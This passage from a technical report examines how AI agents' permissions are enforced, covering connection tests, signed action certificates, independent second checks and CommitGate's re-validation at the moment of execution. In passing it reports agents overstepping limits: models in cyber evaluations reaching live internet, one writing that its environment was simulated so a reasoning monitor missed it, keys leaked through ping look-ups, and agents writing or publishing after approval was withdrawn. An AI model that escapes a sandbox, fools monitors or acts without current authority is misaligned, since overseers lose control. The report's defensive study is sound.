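Even if the equation holds, it shows only that each tool has read the right permissions. Madatha explicitly doesn't assume that the tool enforces them. According to Madatha, Claude Code rejects operations outside the permitted set, while Codex, Windsurf, OpenCode and Kiro do little or nothing to enforce the permissions in an agent's definition. A definition that allows an agent only to read files would therefore stop it from running commands in Claude Code. In Windsurf, it might do no more to restrict the agent than the statement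 "you have no internet access" did in the cyber tests.

Madatha compiled 237 definitions for all seven tools without a format error. The system's checks caught all 45 violations that Madatha planted, such as altered files and excessive permissions. Madatha points out that this doesn't show how well the system would work in practice, because the violations were built to match the checks. These tests, like the checks NOMOS makes when it loads a rule file, can't show what a running system will block.

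The system also measures drift in an agent's written instructions. It treats the old and new versions as sets of words, *A* and *B*, and computes their similarity:

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|.

A score of 0.80 or more counts as low risk. If a file with 100 different words contains the sentence "You should not access the internet" and somebody deletes "not", the score is 99/100 = 0.99, or 1 if "not" also appears elsewhere in the file. The measure would miss this change, which reverses the rule, but comparing exact hashes of the two versions would catch it.

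Madatha also surveyed 10,008 public software projects to see how people manage these settings. Only 31 of 6,145 agent configuration files declared explicit permissions, although the program that searched for them was unreliable. Madatha's main finding is that about 10% of configuration files are exact copies of files in other projects. This is weaker evidence about agents than it seems, because four-fifths of the files in that count are workflows for GitHub's automation service, not agent settings.

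### Testing that the connection fails

Before each run, a small program inside the test environment could try to contact an outside server that the tester controls. If it succeeds, the run doesn't start. This checks whether a message can leave the environment, which neither a generated file nor a matching hash shows. If a machine has an open connection, the program would usually find it on the first attempt, whereas waiting for a model to misuse the connection could take thousands of runs.

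The attempt to connect might fail only because the outside server is down, so the tester should confirm at the same time that a machine with permitted access can reach it. The test program should also run on every machine in the exercise, because a test from the model's starting point alone could miss an open route. Anthropic reports that the machines the model accessed during the evaluation had live internet access. Web requests are only one such route, and in the `ping` attack on Claude Code, address look-ups carried the stolen keys.

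The tester should also check that the model can reach its intended target. Together, the two checks detect both kinds of enforcement error, allowing a forbidden connection and blocking a permitted one. Repeating them during the run would catch a setting that changes after the start. This matters for long runs such as those in Anthropic's incidents, which lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

A connection test finds only the routes it checks, and it can't rule out an unknown flaw in the software that isolates the machines. So Anthropic also wants the model to attempt an escape before the evaluation.

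The case for testing connections is based mostly on hindsight. Anthropic says that validating every internet path beforehand would have helped to reveal the problem sooner, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular gives figures on how often such tests catch a wrong setting. The case is still strong, because the fault was an open connection, which these tests are meant to detect.

Monitoring during a run is better supported by evidence. Experts cited in Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* said monitoring could have detected the connection in time to stop the tests. Anthropic later tried several monitors on its incidents and found that its new live monitors, which block an action before it runs, caught the behaviour reliably. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning after the run missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had repeatedly written that its environment was simulated,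 and the monitor accepted this. An alarm triggered by any connection to an outside address would not have depended on the model's explanation.

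## Action certificates and the independence of a second check

The cyber tests relied largely on one layer of defence, and when it was missing, nothing else reliably stopped the models. A second check on each action could help, but it adds little if it repeats the first check's mistakes. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a system for agents that manage cloud infrastructure. Like SecureClaw, the system has one component approve an action and another check the approval before carrying the action out.

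### From a proposal to a certificate

Suppose that customers can't reach a service, and an operations agent proposes a firewall rule that would let web traffic in through port 443. The agent has no credentials for the cloud, so it can only submit the proposal. The system then does the following:

1. A compiler turns the proposal into a contract *C*, which names the firewall, the change and the way to undo it.
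2. A collector gathers evidence *E*, such as response times, current firewall settings and the incident ticket, and computes a hash of it.
3. A scorer estimates how much harm the change could do.
4. The policy uses this score to decide which approvals the change needs. A firewall change needs votes from several validators, which are separate programs that judge the change, and signatures from human operators.
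5. A component called the airlock checks the policy, the evidence and the approvals. If everything is in order, it signs a certificate for *C*.
6. The broker, the only component whose changes the cloud accepts, verifies the certificate and makes the change.

The score is a weighted sum,

*R*(*C*) = α*B* + β*P* + γ*D* + δ*I* + η*U*,

where *B* stands for the number of systems affected, *P* for extra privileges, *D* for sensitive data, *I* for how hard the change is to undo and *U* for uncertainty. Restarting a service that stores no data scores low and needs only an automatic policy check. Some actions, such as deleting audit logs, are off limits to agents altogether.

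The certificate also records the policy version and an expiry time. The broker refuses a certificate that has expired or been revoked, or that is based on an old policy or outdated evidence.

### Four assumptions and a proof sketch

He and Yu argue that an agent can't change the infrastructure unless its proposal has passed every check that the policy requires. They assume that:

1. The cloud accepts changes only from the broker.
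2. The broker verifies each signature with the airlock's public key and rejects invalid ones.
3. Nobody else has the airlock's private key.
4. The active policy determines which checks a contract needs.

Suppose that a change takes effect. By the first assumption, the broker made it, and by the second, the broker had a validly signed certificate for that contract. Only the airlock could have signed it, by the third. The airlock signs only contracts that it has admitted, and it admits a contract only after the checks required under the fourth. In symbols, with Ω for the certificate:

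Execute(Ω) ⟹ Verify(Ω) ⟹ Admit(*C*) ⟹ *C* passed its required checks.

The step from Verify to Admit also assumes that the airlock's own code works. He and Yu cover this by placing the airlock in the trusted computing base (TCB). The first assumption, complete mediation, fails if, for example, the agent can read an old administrator's key.

The conclusion also depends on the score, which determines the required checks. He and Yu leave the scorer outside the TCB. If the scorer rates a dangerous firewall change as harmless, an automatic policy check may be enough to authorise it, and the proof still holds. In their tests, the scorer matched human experts' choice of checks in 96.8% of cases. They tune it to err towards stricter checks, but they don't report how many of the remaining cases got checks that were too weak.

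### Valid signatures on bad decisions

A valid signature shows that the holder of a key approved this exact content, but not that the approval was right. An airlock whose refund limit was mistakenly set to $5,000 would sign a certificate for a $3,000 refund, and the broker would pay it.

He and Yu built a prototype and ran 500 contracts through it five times each, on one workstation with simulated cloud services. Three engineers had labelled each contract with the right decision. The prototype made 68.2% of its decisions without asking a person, but 0.4% was its rate of unsafe admissions, meaning approvals that broke the policy or went against what people wanted. If that is a share of all 2,500 attempts, there were ten such approvals, and each would have had a valid certificate because the design gives one to every approved contract.

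This rate is hard to interpret because He and Yu don't say how many contracts the system should have refused. If 50 of the 500 were forbidden, the ten unsafe approvals would be out of 250 forbidden attempts, a miss rate of 4%. The broker typically verified a certificate in 0.15 milliseconds, while an approval that needed validators typically took 185 milliseconds. The broker is faster because it doesn't judge the change again.

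Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, describes an executor that likewise accepts only a signed approval for the exact action. In tests on one machine, none of 10,000 direct calls that skipped the approval step succeeded. A million copies of one request, sent by 64 workers, produced no double execution. Fatmi also reports a "coverage" of 0.9993 in normal operation, defined as

1 − (executions without a valid approval) / (all attempts).

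Read literally, this means that 7 in 10,000 attempts took effect without approval, which contradicts the other results. Fatmi attributes the gap to deliberate faults and malformed requests, so the figure probably counts attempts that lacked approval, whether or not they took effect.

The policy had a much larger effect in a public test of another system that uses signatures. *Before the Tool Call* describes a contest with a $5,000 bounty in which people tried to talk an agent into forbidden actions. They succeeded 74.6% of the time under a permissive policy, while none of the 879 attempts by a comparable group succeeded under a restrictive one. The attacks could have succeeded under the permissive policy even with perfect signatures.

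### Checking the record afterwards

A second component can also examine what the agent has already done. Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, describe a system in which a gateway allows or denies each action, an effector carries it out and a recorder signs an entry for every event. Each entry contains a hash of the one before it. A validator then tests the record against five invariants, conditions that must hold in every valid record:

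- The run starts from an approval under a contract that was in force.
- Every effect has an earlier approval from the gateway that covers that type of action.
- No effect follows from a denied request.
- The signatures and hashes show that nobody has altered, removed or reordered an entry.
- The inputs declared for each entry match the saved copies, so that somebody can replay the run.

Suppose an agent may look up share prices but not trade. It asks to buy shares, and the gateway denies the request. If a bug makes the effector place the order anyway, the validator rejects the record because it contains an effect after a denial, but by then the shares have been bought.

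Rhodes and Kang list six classes of threat. Some have a safeguard that acts before the effect, while others show up only in the record:

| Threat | Safeguard beforehand | What the validator can find afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised execution | The gateway refuses the action | A missing or expired approval |
| Bypassing the gateway | Only the effector has the credentials | A recorded effect without a valid approval |
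| An effect after a denial | The effector obeys the gateway | A recorded effect that follows a denial |
| An altered or invented record | The recorder protects its key | A broken signature or hash |
| Preventing an accurate replay | The system saves the inputs | A missing input, if the record declares it |
| Escaped credentials | The operator protects the keys | Nothing, if the effect isn't recorded |

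The last case is the most serious. If the agent found a key for the brokerage account and traded directly, the record could look perfect. Rhodes and Kang include this possibility in their theorem. The probability that an attacker gets a valid record for a run that broke one of the guarantees is at most

negl + ε(trace) + ε(inputs) + ε(clock).

Here negl is the tiny chance of breaking the cryptography. The other terms are the chances that the system fails to record an effect, that a step uses an undeclared input, and that the recorder's clock runs out of order. Rhodes and Kang give no values for these chances, which depend on the installation. An operator can reduce the chance of an unrecorded effect by giving only the effector the credentials to make changes, and by having it wait for the recorder's acknowledgement before each change.

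A late check can still prevent further harm. If the record passes, the system issues a certificate, and a scheduler can require that certificate before starting the next task. But the gateway signs the certificate with the same key it uses for the original approvals, so a thief with that key could forge both.

The prototype added about 2.7 milliseconds per run on a single machine. Its validator rejected every record in 10,000 trials that bypassed the gateway and 10,000 that altered the record, and it accepted every unmodified record. Rhodes and Kang point out that these results follow from how they built the checks. They report no such trials for the other four threats. They acknowledge that if a contract authorises a harmful action, the run passes every test.

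### Four kinds of second check

A second check could reconsider the decision itself, and what it can catch depends on how much it shares with the first. Take the shop's rule of at most $500 in refunds per order. Three things could go wrong:

- **Compiler error:** the written rule is right, but the compiled rule allows $500 per call.
- **Engine error:** the compiled rule is right, but the program that applies it has a bug.
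- **Policy error:** the written rule is wrong, for example because somebody typed $5,000.

| Second check | Compiler error | Engine error | Policy error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify the signature | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Recompute with the same compiled policy and engine | Misses it | Catches only a temporary fault or tampering on the first machine | Misses it |
| Recompute with a separately written engine | Catches it only if a separate compiler also translates the written rule | Catches it unless both engines have the same bug | Misses it |
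| Apply a separately written policy | Catches it unless both policies contain the same misreading | Catches it only if a different engine runs the second policy | Catches it unless the second author makes the same mistake |

Verifying a signature still catches a change that the other checks can miss. Suppose the shop approves a refund of $120 and an attacker changes it to $450. Recomputing the decision finds nothing wrong, since the rule allows $450, but the signature over the original request no longer matches.

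Cedar's developers used the third kind of check when they compared the Rust code with the Lean model, but in testing rather than on each live request.

Even separately written policies can share an error if both are based on the same text, as NOMOS's two sets of airline rules were. The shop would gain more from a rule based on a different source. For example, its finance department could require that total refunds on an order never exceed what the customer paid. That rule would stop ten refunds of $499 on a $1,200 order, even if the refund policy had the wrong limit and the compiler applied it to each call separately.

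The validators in He and Yu's system come closest to the fourth kind, because they judge the change before the airlock signs. He and Yu require them to use different models and prompts, but warn that the models may still share biases from training. The prototype needed approval from only two of its three validators, so two that made the same mistake could outvote the third, unless the third was the security validator, which had a veto.

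### The arithmetic of a shared error

An independent check is a second decision on the same action by a component that doesn't share the first one's likely errors. A calculation with invented rates shows how much this matters. Suppose that the first check misses 2% of forbidden actions. Half of these misses come from a policy error that the second check shares, and the second check misses 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 forbidden actions:

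- The first check lets through 200.
- The second check lets through all 100 that involve the shared error.
- It also lets through 5% of the other 100, which is 5.

Together they miss 105 actions, or

1% + (1% × 5%) = 1% + 0.05% = 1.05%.

If the checks, with error rates of 2% and 5%, failed independently, both would miss 2% × 5% = 0.1% of actions, or 10 in 10,000. Multiplying the two rates here would underestimate the risk by a factor of about ten.

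More generally, if the first check misses a share *m*₁, a fraction *s* of those misses is shared, and the second check misses a share *m*₂ of the others, the combined rate is

*m*₁ × (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *m*₂).

Making the second check perfect on everything except the shared error would reduce the misses only from 105 to 100. Cutting the shared fraction from a half to a tenth, at the same accuracy, would reduce them to 20 + 9 = 29. In this example, the shop should focus on making the second check different from the first rather than more accurate.

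A second check that differs from the first can also block more authorised actions, because an action goes ahead only if both checks allow it. Suppose the first check wrongly blocks 3% of authorised actions and the second 4%. If their errors overlap as much as possible, 4% of authorised actions are refused. If their errors are independent, the rate is 1 − (0.97 × 0.96) ≈ 6.9%.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

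Software engineers tested the assumption of independence long before AI agents existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a voter compares the outputs and picks the majority result if they differ. The method depends on the programs failing on different inputs.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested this with 27 versions of a program, written independently from one specification. According to Ganssle, who edits an engineering newsletter, the versions came from two universities, and each went through a million automated tests.

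*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that versions of the same program were extremely reliable individually, but that several failed on the same input substantially more often than expected. Knight and Leveson rejected their model of independent failures at the 99% confidence level. Copying does not explain the result, because the programmers had worked separately.

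The experiment covered one problem, and Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to it. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, they stressed that they had examined only one hypothesis, that failures are statistically independent. Their result doesn't show that extra versions are useless. In the invented example, the second check still cuts the misses almost in half.

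The question has become practical again because language models make extra versions easy to produce. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started to generate many programs from one specification. If the same model writes two policy engines, or translates the refund rule twice, it may well repeat its own mistakes. The 1986 experiment used human programmers, so we can't use it to estimate how often this happens, but it gives good reason not to assume that the versions will fail independently.

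A company can look for shared errors by running both checks on the same forbidden actions and counting how many get past both. With a combined miss rate of 1.05%, the chance of at least one such case in 300 actions is

1 − (1 − 0.0105)³⁰⁰ ≈ 96%.

At a rate of 0.1%, it is about 26%. A few hundred test actions could therefore expose a problem of this size, provided they resemble real ones and the labeller has labelled them correctly. If the labeller shared the misreading of the rule built into both checks, they would label the dangerous actions as permitted, and the test would not reveal the problem.

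Much rarer failures are harder to measure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify the assumption of independence for software that must almost never fail.

### Requirements that a program can test

"The payment service must respect approvals" is too vague to test. *From Intent to Execution Grant*, a conformance profile from September 2026, makes such requirements precise for high-risk actions. A conformance profile lists what a system must do before its makers can claim that it follows a standard. This one gives an approved action a grant that the system can use once. If id(*x*) is a hash of the exact approved action *x*, one requirement is:

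id(*x′*) ≠ id(*x*) ⟹ the grant for *x* can't be used for *x′*.

In the paper's example, a company's treasury has authorised a transfer of up to 10,000 USDC, a digital currency, to Alice. The agent proposes sending 7,500. A fixed root policy allows up to 10,000, and an operational policy, which can only add restrictions, lowers this to 9,000. The system must also have valid evidence that Alice is an approved recipient, that the account has enough money and that enough people have approved the transfer. It then issues the grant, and a tester can change one thing at a time:

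| Change | Required result |
|---|---|
| The recipient becomes Bob | Refuse |
| The approval expires before the transfer | Refuse |
| Evidence is missing, unknown or contradictory | Refuse |
| The policy version changes | Refuse until the system has decided again |
| 32 requests use the grant at the same moment | Exactly one transfer |
| Someone revokes the grant as a request arrives | Whichever the system processes first takes effect |

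The profile has four levels. Level 0 requires clear decisions with reasons, and level 1 ties each decision to one exact action and the policy versions behind it. Level 2 adds single-use grants and is the minimum for claiming full conformance. Level 3 adds a separately specified verifier and a published set of tests.

The paper's implementation gave the expected result in all 34 tests of decisions and all 15 tests of how it handles grants. In each of 100 trials with 32 simultaneous requests, exactly one request succeeded. The same team wrote the requirements, the code and the expected answers, and the grants existed only in one computer's memory. The results show that the requirements are precise enough to test, but they are weak evidence of how a real payment system would perform.

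The implementation also has a verifier that recomputes each decision without calling the original decision code. During development, the verifier and the original code gave different reasons for refusing a transfer with an empty target. One classed it as a malformed request and the other as a mismatch with what the user had authorised. No money was at risk, since both reasons lead to a refusal, but the comparison exposed an ambiguity that the team then fixed.

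The verifier isn't fully independent, and the paper doesn't claim that it is. Both programs use the same code to put a request into standard form and compute its hash. If this code accidentally left out the amount, a transfer of 8,900 would have the same hash as the approved transfer of 7,500. Both programs would accept it, because 8,900 is still within the policy limits. A tester could catch this mistake without a second implementation by changing each field of the request in turn and checking that the hash changes.

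## CommitGate and re-validation at the moment of execution

A valid signature and a matching hash show that the payment service has received the request somebody approved, but not that the approval still stands. Suppose a manager at the shop approves a $450 refund and the agent prepares it. The manager then learns that the customer never returned the goods, and withdraws the approval. If the payment service relies on what the agent read earlier, it still pays the refund and reports success.

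A time-of-check to time-of-use failure occurs when a program checks a condition, then acts as if it still holds after it has changed. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveys 39 papers and lists authorisation that is "checked once and trusted forever" as one of four root causes of the problems they study.

The remedy is executor-side re-validation. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, describes CommitGate, a monitor built around it.

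### How long the gap stays open

Operating systems have had this problem for decades. A program might check a file by name and then use the same name to open it, but by then the name points to a different file. With an agent, the gap between the check and the action lasts at least as long as the language model takes to choose its next step, often several seconds.

*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-source browser agents. In one test, the agent had to buy a ticket if it cost at most $600. The page showed $500 when the agent read it and $700 by the time it clicked, and all ten agents failed. Some also clicked at fixed screen coordinates, so they hit an advertisement if one had moved into that spot.

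Warning the model in the prompt that pages can change made no measurable difference. A program that watched the page while the model was thinking, and cancelled the click if anything relevant had changed, prevented the failure in all 14 test cases. It reduced the gap between checking the page and clicking from about ten seconds to 0.13 seconds. Jiang and colleagues tried it on only one agent, and they acknowledge that harmless changes, such as a new advertisement, can also stop the agent. The remaining gap is hard to remove because browsers can't check a page and click on it in a single step.

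Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, studied the gap between one tool call and the next. They took 66 tasks from AgentDojo and judged by hand that 56 of them relied on something that could change between two calls. They then tried three defences:

- **Rewriting the user's request** to discourage risky plans reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- **Monitoring the agent's plan** for risky pairs of tools, which a language model had labelled in advance, detected 25% of the vulnerable reference sequences but only 14% of those the agent planned itself.
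- **Fusing two tools into one**, so that the model doesn't have to think between the calls, cut the gap in the Slack tasks from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

With all three in place, the share of runs containing a vulnerable sequence fell from 12% to 8%, a difference of two or three tasks out of 66.

The plan monitor looks for sequences that could go wrong but doesn't check whether anything has changed, so it would stop safe sequences as well as dangerous ones. Fusing tools is more useful, but another program can still change the data in the remaining 0.07 seconds unless the service locks it. CommitGate doesn't change the agent's plan and has the executor check the current facts.

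### Seventeen fixed flaws in agent products

Shortening the gap would not have prevented most of the failures that Santos-Grueiro found in deployed products. These failures come from security advisories, which are public notices about software flaws, for the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. Before reading the advisories, Santos-Grueiro decided to include only flaws that the vendor had fixed and in which the product had caused a lasting effect beyond what an approval, an allowlist entry or an operator's policy allowed.

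In five of the seventeen advisories that qualified, an approval stayed in force after a change to something it depended on, such as a file, a setting or a policy. In the other twelve, no such change was needed, because the approval did not cover what the product did. For example, the product had recorded or displayed the request without some of its details. A check at the moment of execution that the approval was still in force would have passed all twelve, so the executor also has to compare the approved action with the one it is about to perform.

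These numbers don't measure how often such flaws occur. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, and Santos-Grueiro left out four others because people could reasonably disagree about how to classify them. A language model applied the same rules independently and agreed with Santos-Grueiro on whether to include an advisory in 18 of 21 cases.

### The five parts of a justification

To commit an action is to make its effect permanent. Santos-Grueiro's rule, commit-time authorisation, allows an action to commit only if at least one complete justification for that exact action holds at that moment. A justification is a set of signed claims, and it can have five parts. For an agent that wants to close a customer's support ticket, they could be:

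| Part | General requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | The permission is still live | The manager hasn't withdrawn the approval |
| Premises | The facts behind the permission still hold | The ticket hasn't changed since the manager read it |
| Dependencies | The steps that the action relies on are complete | The customer's refund has gone through |
| Binding | The permission covers this exact action | The approval is for closing this ticket |
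| Eligibility | The process making the request may still act | Nobody has cancelled the agent's task |

Let σ be the state of the world at the moment of commitment, *c* the exact action and 𝒞 the set of justifications on offer. In slightly simplified notation, *c* may commit if and only if

∃ *J* ∈ 𝒞: Grant(*J*, σ) ∧ Premises(*J*, σ) ∧ Dependencies(*J*, σ) ∧ Binding(*J*, *c*) ∧ Eligibility(*J*, σ).

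A single justification *J* must pass every test. The policy specifies which parts an action needs, but it must always require a grant and a binding. It also sets whose signature counts for each part, so the agent can't vouch for its own approval.

If two managers have each approved the action and one withdraws, the other's justification is still enough. If a required claim is missing from every justification, CommitGate refuses the action and reports that evidence is missing.

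Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, describes a company platform that was supposed to limit users to one workspace. When the platform failed to connect a session to its workspace, it let the session continue with access that wasn't limited to any workspace. No attacker was involved. The engineers fixed this by making the request fail whenever the connection failed.

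### Approvals 3 and 4, versions 7 and 8

All the claims must belong to the same justification, because claims that are each true can still mislead when combined. Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with two approvals for a change to a ticket. The details below are invented, but the numbers are from the paper.

Suppose the ticket is at version 7 when Ana gives approval 3 for closing it. The customer then adds a serious complaint, which creates version 8. Ben reads the new version and gives approval 4, but later withdraws it.

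| | Is the approval live? | Which version was it for? | Is that version current? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 (Ana) | Yes | 7 | No |
| Approval 4 (Ben) | No | 8 | Yes |

Neither approval justifies closing the ticket, because Ana hasn't seen the complaint and Ben no longer agrees. But a monitor that checks each part separately could combine the live grant from approval 3 with the current version from approval 4. Both claims are true and properly signed, so the monitor would close the ticket.

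The mistake is a familiar one in logic:

(∃ *J*: Grant(*J*, σ)) ∧ (∃ *J*: Premises(*J*, σ)) does not imply ∃ *J*: (Grant(*J*, σ) ∧ Premises(*J*, σ)).

CommitGate prevents it by having each issuer sign the justification's identifier into its claim and by rejecting any set of claims with different identifiers. In a test built around this case, CommitGate refused the combined claims, but the write went through when Santos-Grueiro removed the identifier check. None of the 17 advisories involved this kind of mixing, so the evidence for it comes only from constructed cases.

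If Ben had not withdrawn approval 4, CommitGate would still reject the mixture, but it would accept approval 4's own claims and close the ticket.

### Why the check and the change must be one step

CommitGate checks the justifications and selects the first complete one before it calls the executor. But someone could withdraw the approval just after this check, so the executor has to check again. That second check must be atomic with the change, which means nothing else can happen between them.

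If one database holds both the ticket and its approvals, it can do this by locking the records, checking the justification, closing the ticket and then releasing the lock. A withdrawal that arrives during this sequence has to wait until the ticket is closed. When Santos-Grueiro tried a similar sequence with and without the lock, the withdrawal waited in the first case, but in the second it took effect before the write, which still went through.

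Santos-Grueiro also compared four setups on three small services, using 12 authorised and 12 unauthorised actions for each setup:

| Setup | Authorised actions carried out | Unauthorised actions carried out |
|---|---:|---:|
| No check | 12 | 12 |
| A separate check of the resource just before the change | 12 | 9 |
| An executor that checks everything atomically | 12 | 0 |
| CommitGate with the same executor | 12 | 0 |

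The separate check missed every change that came after it. It also let through forged claims because it only looked at the resource.

The last two rows are identical, so CommitGate adds no safety if the executor already makes every check atomically, though it does refuse earlier and report more clearly what was missing. If the executor leaves some checks to CommitGate, the guarantee depends on both components.

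A company could also write the rule in Cedar. One Cedar policy matched CommitGate's answer in all 30 test cases, but other code still had to look up the current facts and verify the signatures. The tests did not include an executor.

### When another service holds the approval

A lock is less useful when approvals are in one service and tickets in another, because the ticket service can't stop the approval service from changing its records. CommitGate handles this with a reservation that works only once:

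1. The approval service checks that the justification is complete and current.
2. It issues a reservation for the exact action, which names the ticket's version and the policy's version. The reservation also contains an expiry time and a unique number.
3. The ticket service checks the reservation, makes the change and marks the number as used, all in one step.

Agenra also uses up a permission, but it does so before the tool runs, so a failed call still counts.

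Santos-Grueiro tested this arrangement in 300 runs with five language models. In the cases below, the ticket stayed at version 7 and only the approval changed:

| Defence | Approval withdrawn before the first check | Approval withdrawn after the first check |
|---|---|---|
| Check the ticket's version | Change goes through | Change goes through |
| Read both services again before the change | Refused | Change goes through |
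| CommitGate with a reservation | Refused | Refused |

In the bottom-right case, the withdrawal came before the approval service had issued a reservation, so the service refused to issue one. Once a reservation exists, withdrawing the approval no longer stops the action. In a separate test with a simulated clock, the approval service issued a reservation at time 10 that expired at time 12. Somebody withdrew the approval at time 11, but the ticket service still accepted the reservation until time 12.

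The expiry time limits this delay. If a reservation lasts for τ seconds and each service's clock is accurate to within ε seconds, the ticket service can use it at most

τ + 2ε

seconds after its issue. With a one-second reservation and clocks accurate to 10 milliseconds, that is 1.02 seconds. A company that needs withdrawals to take effect immediately would need a way to cancel reservations, or a transaction that both services join.

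Even so, a reservation is safer than a credential that stays valid for a fixed period. Tallam cites work by Parakhin on how many unauthorised operations an agent can perform before such a credential expires. The number grows with *v* × *T*, where *v* is the agent's speed and *T* is the credential's lifetime. An agent that makes 20 calls per second could make 1,200 with a credential that lasts one minute, while a reservation allows only one.

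A very short reservation may expire before a program can use it. When 16 programs each changed a different ticket on one cloud machine, 95.5% of the changes finished within a 100-millisecond limit. But when 16 programs tried to change the same ticket, only one succeeded, even with a ten-second limit, because its change created a new version and made the other 15 approvals outdated. Those refusals follow the policy, but on a busy ticket they could lead to many repeated requests for approval.

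### What models do when an approval changes

Santos-Grueiro tested whether a model would notice that an approval had changed and stop by itself. Five models received 18 tasks that each ended in a lasting change to a local service. The prompt allowed the change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. During the task, the test software withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions.

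In one version of the test the agent got no signal. In another, the service included a notice with the result of the agent's preparatory step. In a third, the agent had a tool for checking the approval's status. The table shows how many tasks the agent completed through an unauthorised change when the executor had no check:

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
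| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable has fewer runs because Anthropic's service refused the others under its cybersecurity rules, so its results come from a selected set of tasks.

The notice worked very well for the three strongest models. Most of Qwen's failures with the notice came from sending the final request together with the preparatory one, before the notice could arrive. The status tool helped only when the model used it. GPT checked the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, while Sonnet did so in 12.

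The first column is partly unfair to the models, because in many of those runs they had no way to discover that anything had changed. But in 14 runs per model, an ordinary look at the service would have revealed it, and Qwen, Gemma, GPT and Sonnet each still made the unauthorised change in 8 to 13 of those runs.

With a check in the executor, no unauthorised change went through, but this was certain in advance because the executor and the scoring used the same rule. The agents' behaviour after the executor refused a change is more informative. In 42 runs per model, there was still an authorised way to finish the task, such as getting a fresh copy of the ticket. GPT found it in 30 of these runs, Fable in 29 and Qwen in 9. Fable's 13 failures were all runs that Anthropic's service had refused.

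Ordinary benchmarks can miss these failures. Santos-Grueiro added a revocable permission to three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, and withdrew it just before the agent's first change. Without a check that the permission was still valid, Gemma, GPT, Fable and Sonnet completed all 12 runs, and the benchmark gave every run full marks. It scores only the final database, which doesn't record whether the agent still had permission.

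### Coding agents and human approvals

In the next experiment, OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, had to fix two bugs from the history of a real software library and publish each fix to production. A release service outside the agent's sandbox controlled the permission to publish, and in some runs it withdrew that permission after the agent had read it.

When the release service checked only that the code repository was in the expected state, GPT, Fable and Sonnet published in all 12 of these runs. When it also checked the permission in the same step as the publication, no publications with a revoked permission went through, and all 12 with a valid permission succeeded. After a silent withdrawal, the agents followed the release instructions in 11 of 12 runs and published to a staging area instead, for which they had a separate permission. In the other run, they stopped.

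Every fix these three models published passed its tests, including the 12 they had no permission to publish. Qwen and Gemma rarely reached the point of publishing a fix, so their runs provide little evidence about the check.

LangChain, the agent framework that FORGE also supports, can pause for a person to approve a tool call. It shows the person the ticket's state at the time of the request, waits for an answer and then runs the tool without checking the ticket again. Santos-Grueiro changed the relevant facts during this pause. In 23 runs that reached this point, all 28 waiting writes went through without valid authority. CommitGate refused all 28 in the matching runs.

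The strongest argument for a check in the executor is that the model had no turn between the change and the execution, so it couldn't have stopped the write, however carefully it checked. After CommitGate's refusals, GPT, Fable, Sonnet and Gemma reread the ticket in all 20 of their runs, then made 19 authorised writes and no unauthorised ones.

In another LangChain test, without outside interference, each model requested two edits to a ticket at once, and a reviewer approved both at version 7. The first edit created version 8, so the second approval was out of date. LangChain made both edits, while CommitGate refused the second. This refusal would be a nuisance if the reviewer had meant to approve both edits together.

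The refusal follows from a policy that ties each approval to the whole ticket, so any edit invalidates the approval. Under that policy, CommitGate also refused writes after changes to fields that the agent hadn't read. A more precise policy can avoid such refusals. In nine cases where somebody had changed something unrelated, CommitGate refused all nine when the claims depended on a counter for the whole service, but allowed all nine when they depended only on facts relevant to the action. However, a narrower claim is more likely to leave out a fact that matters.

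### The cost in time

At admission, its first check of a proposed action, CommitGate took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer than a simpler program that made the same checks and used the same kind of reservation. The difference therefore measures the time added by CommitGate's way of packaging the evidence, and leaves out most of the time spent checking again. The whole process, including the reservation and the change, typically took 47 to 57 milliseconds. Both times are negligible for an agent that spends several seconds on each decision.

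### What the Lean proofs cover

Santos-Grueiro proved the main claims in Lean for a mathematical model of CommitGate. In that model, anyone can withdraw approvals or change facts between the executor's steps. If every action passes through the executor, and the executor checks and acts in one step, every action has a complete and current justification when it takes effect.

The Lean files contain 139 theorems, 20 of which are counterexamples that show where the guarantee does not hold. For instance, an unauthorised change can still occur if the executor relies on an earlier check, if a write bypasses the executor, or if the policy is incomplete.

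The running services are written in Python and, as with Cedar's Rust code, no proof connects them to the model. The CommitGate proofs also don't cover the cryptography, crash recovery, or policy changes while the system is running.

The stronger result about approvals 3 and 4 requires honest issuers. Suppose the approval service mistakenly issues Ana's approval and a claim about version 8 under a single identifier. The claims then match, and CommitGate accepts them even though Ana only saw version 7. Neither of the prototypes that use separate services fully meets the honest-issuer condition. In one of them, the version claim records which version the agent observed, and the tests ensured that this was the version the manager had approved.

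### What checking again cannot repair

A second check at the moment of execution applies the same policy as the first, so it repeats any mistake in that policy. Rashidi found that every enforcement mechanism in the survey assumes an honest policy author and does not address mistakes in writing the policy.

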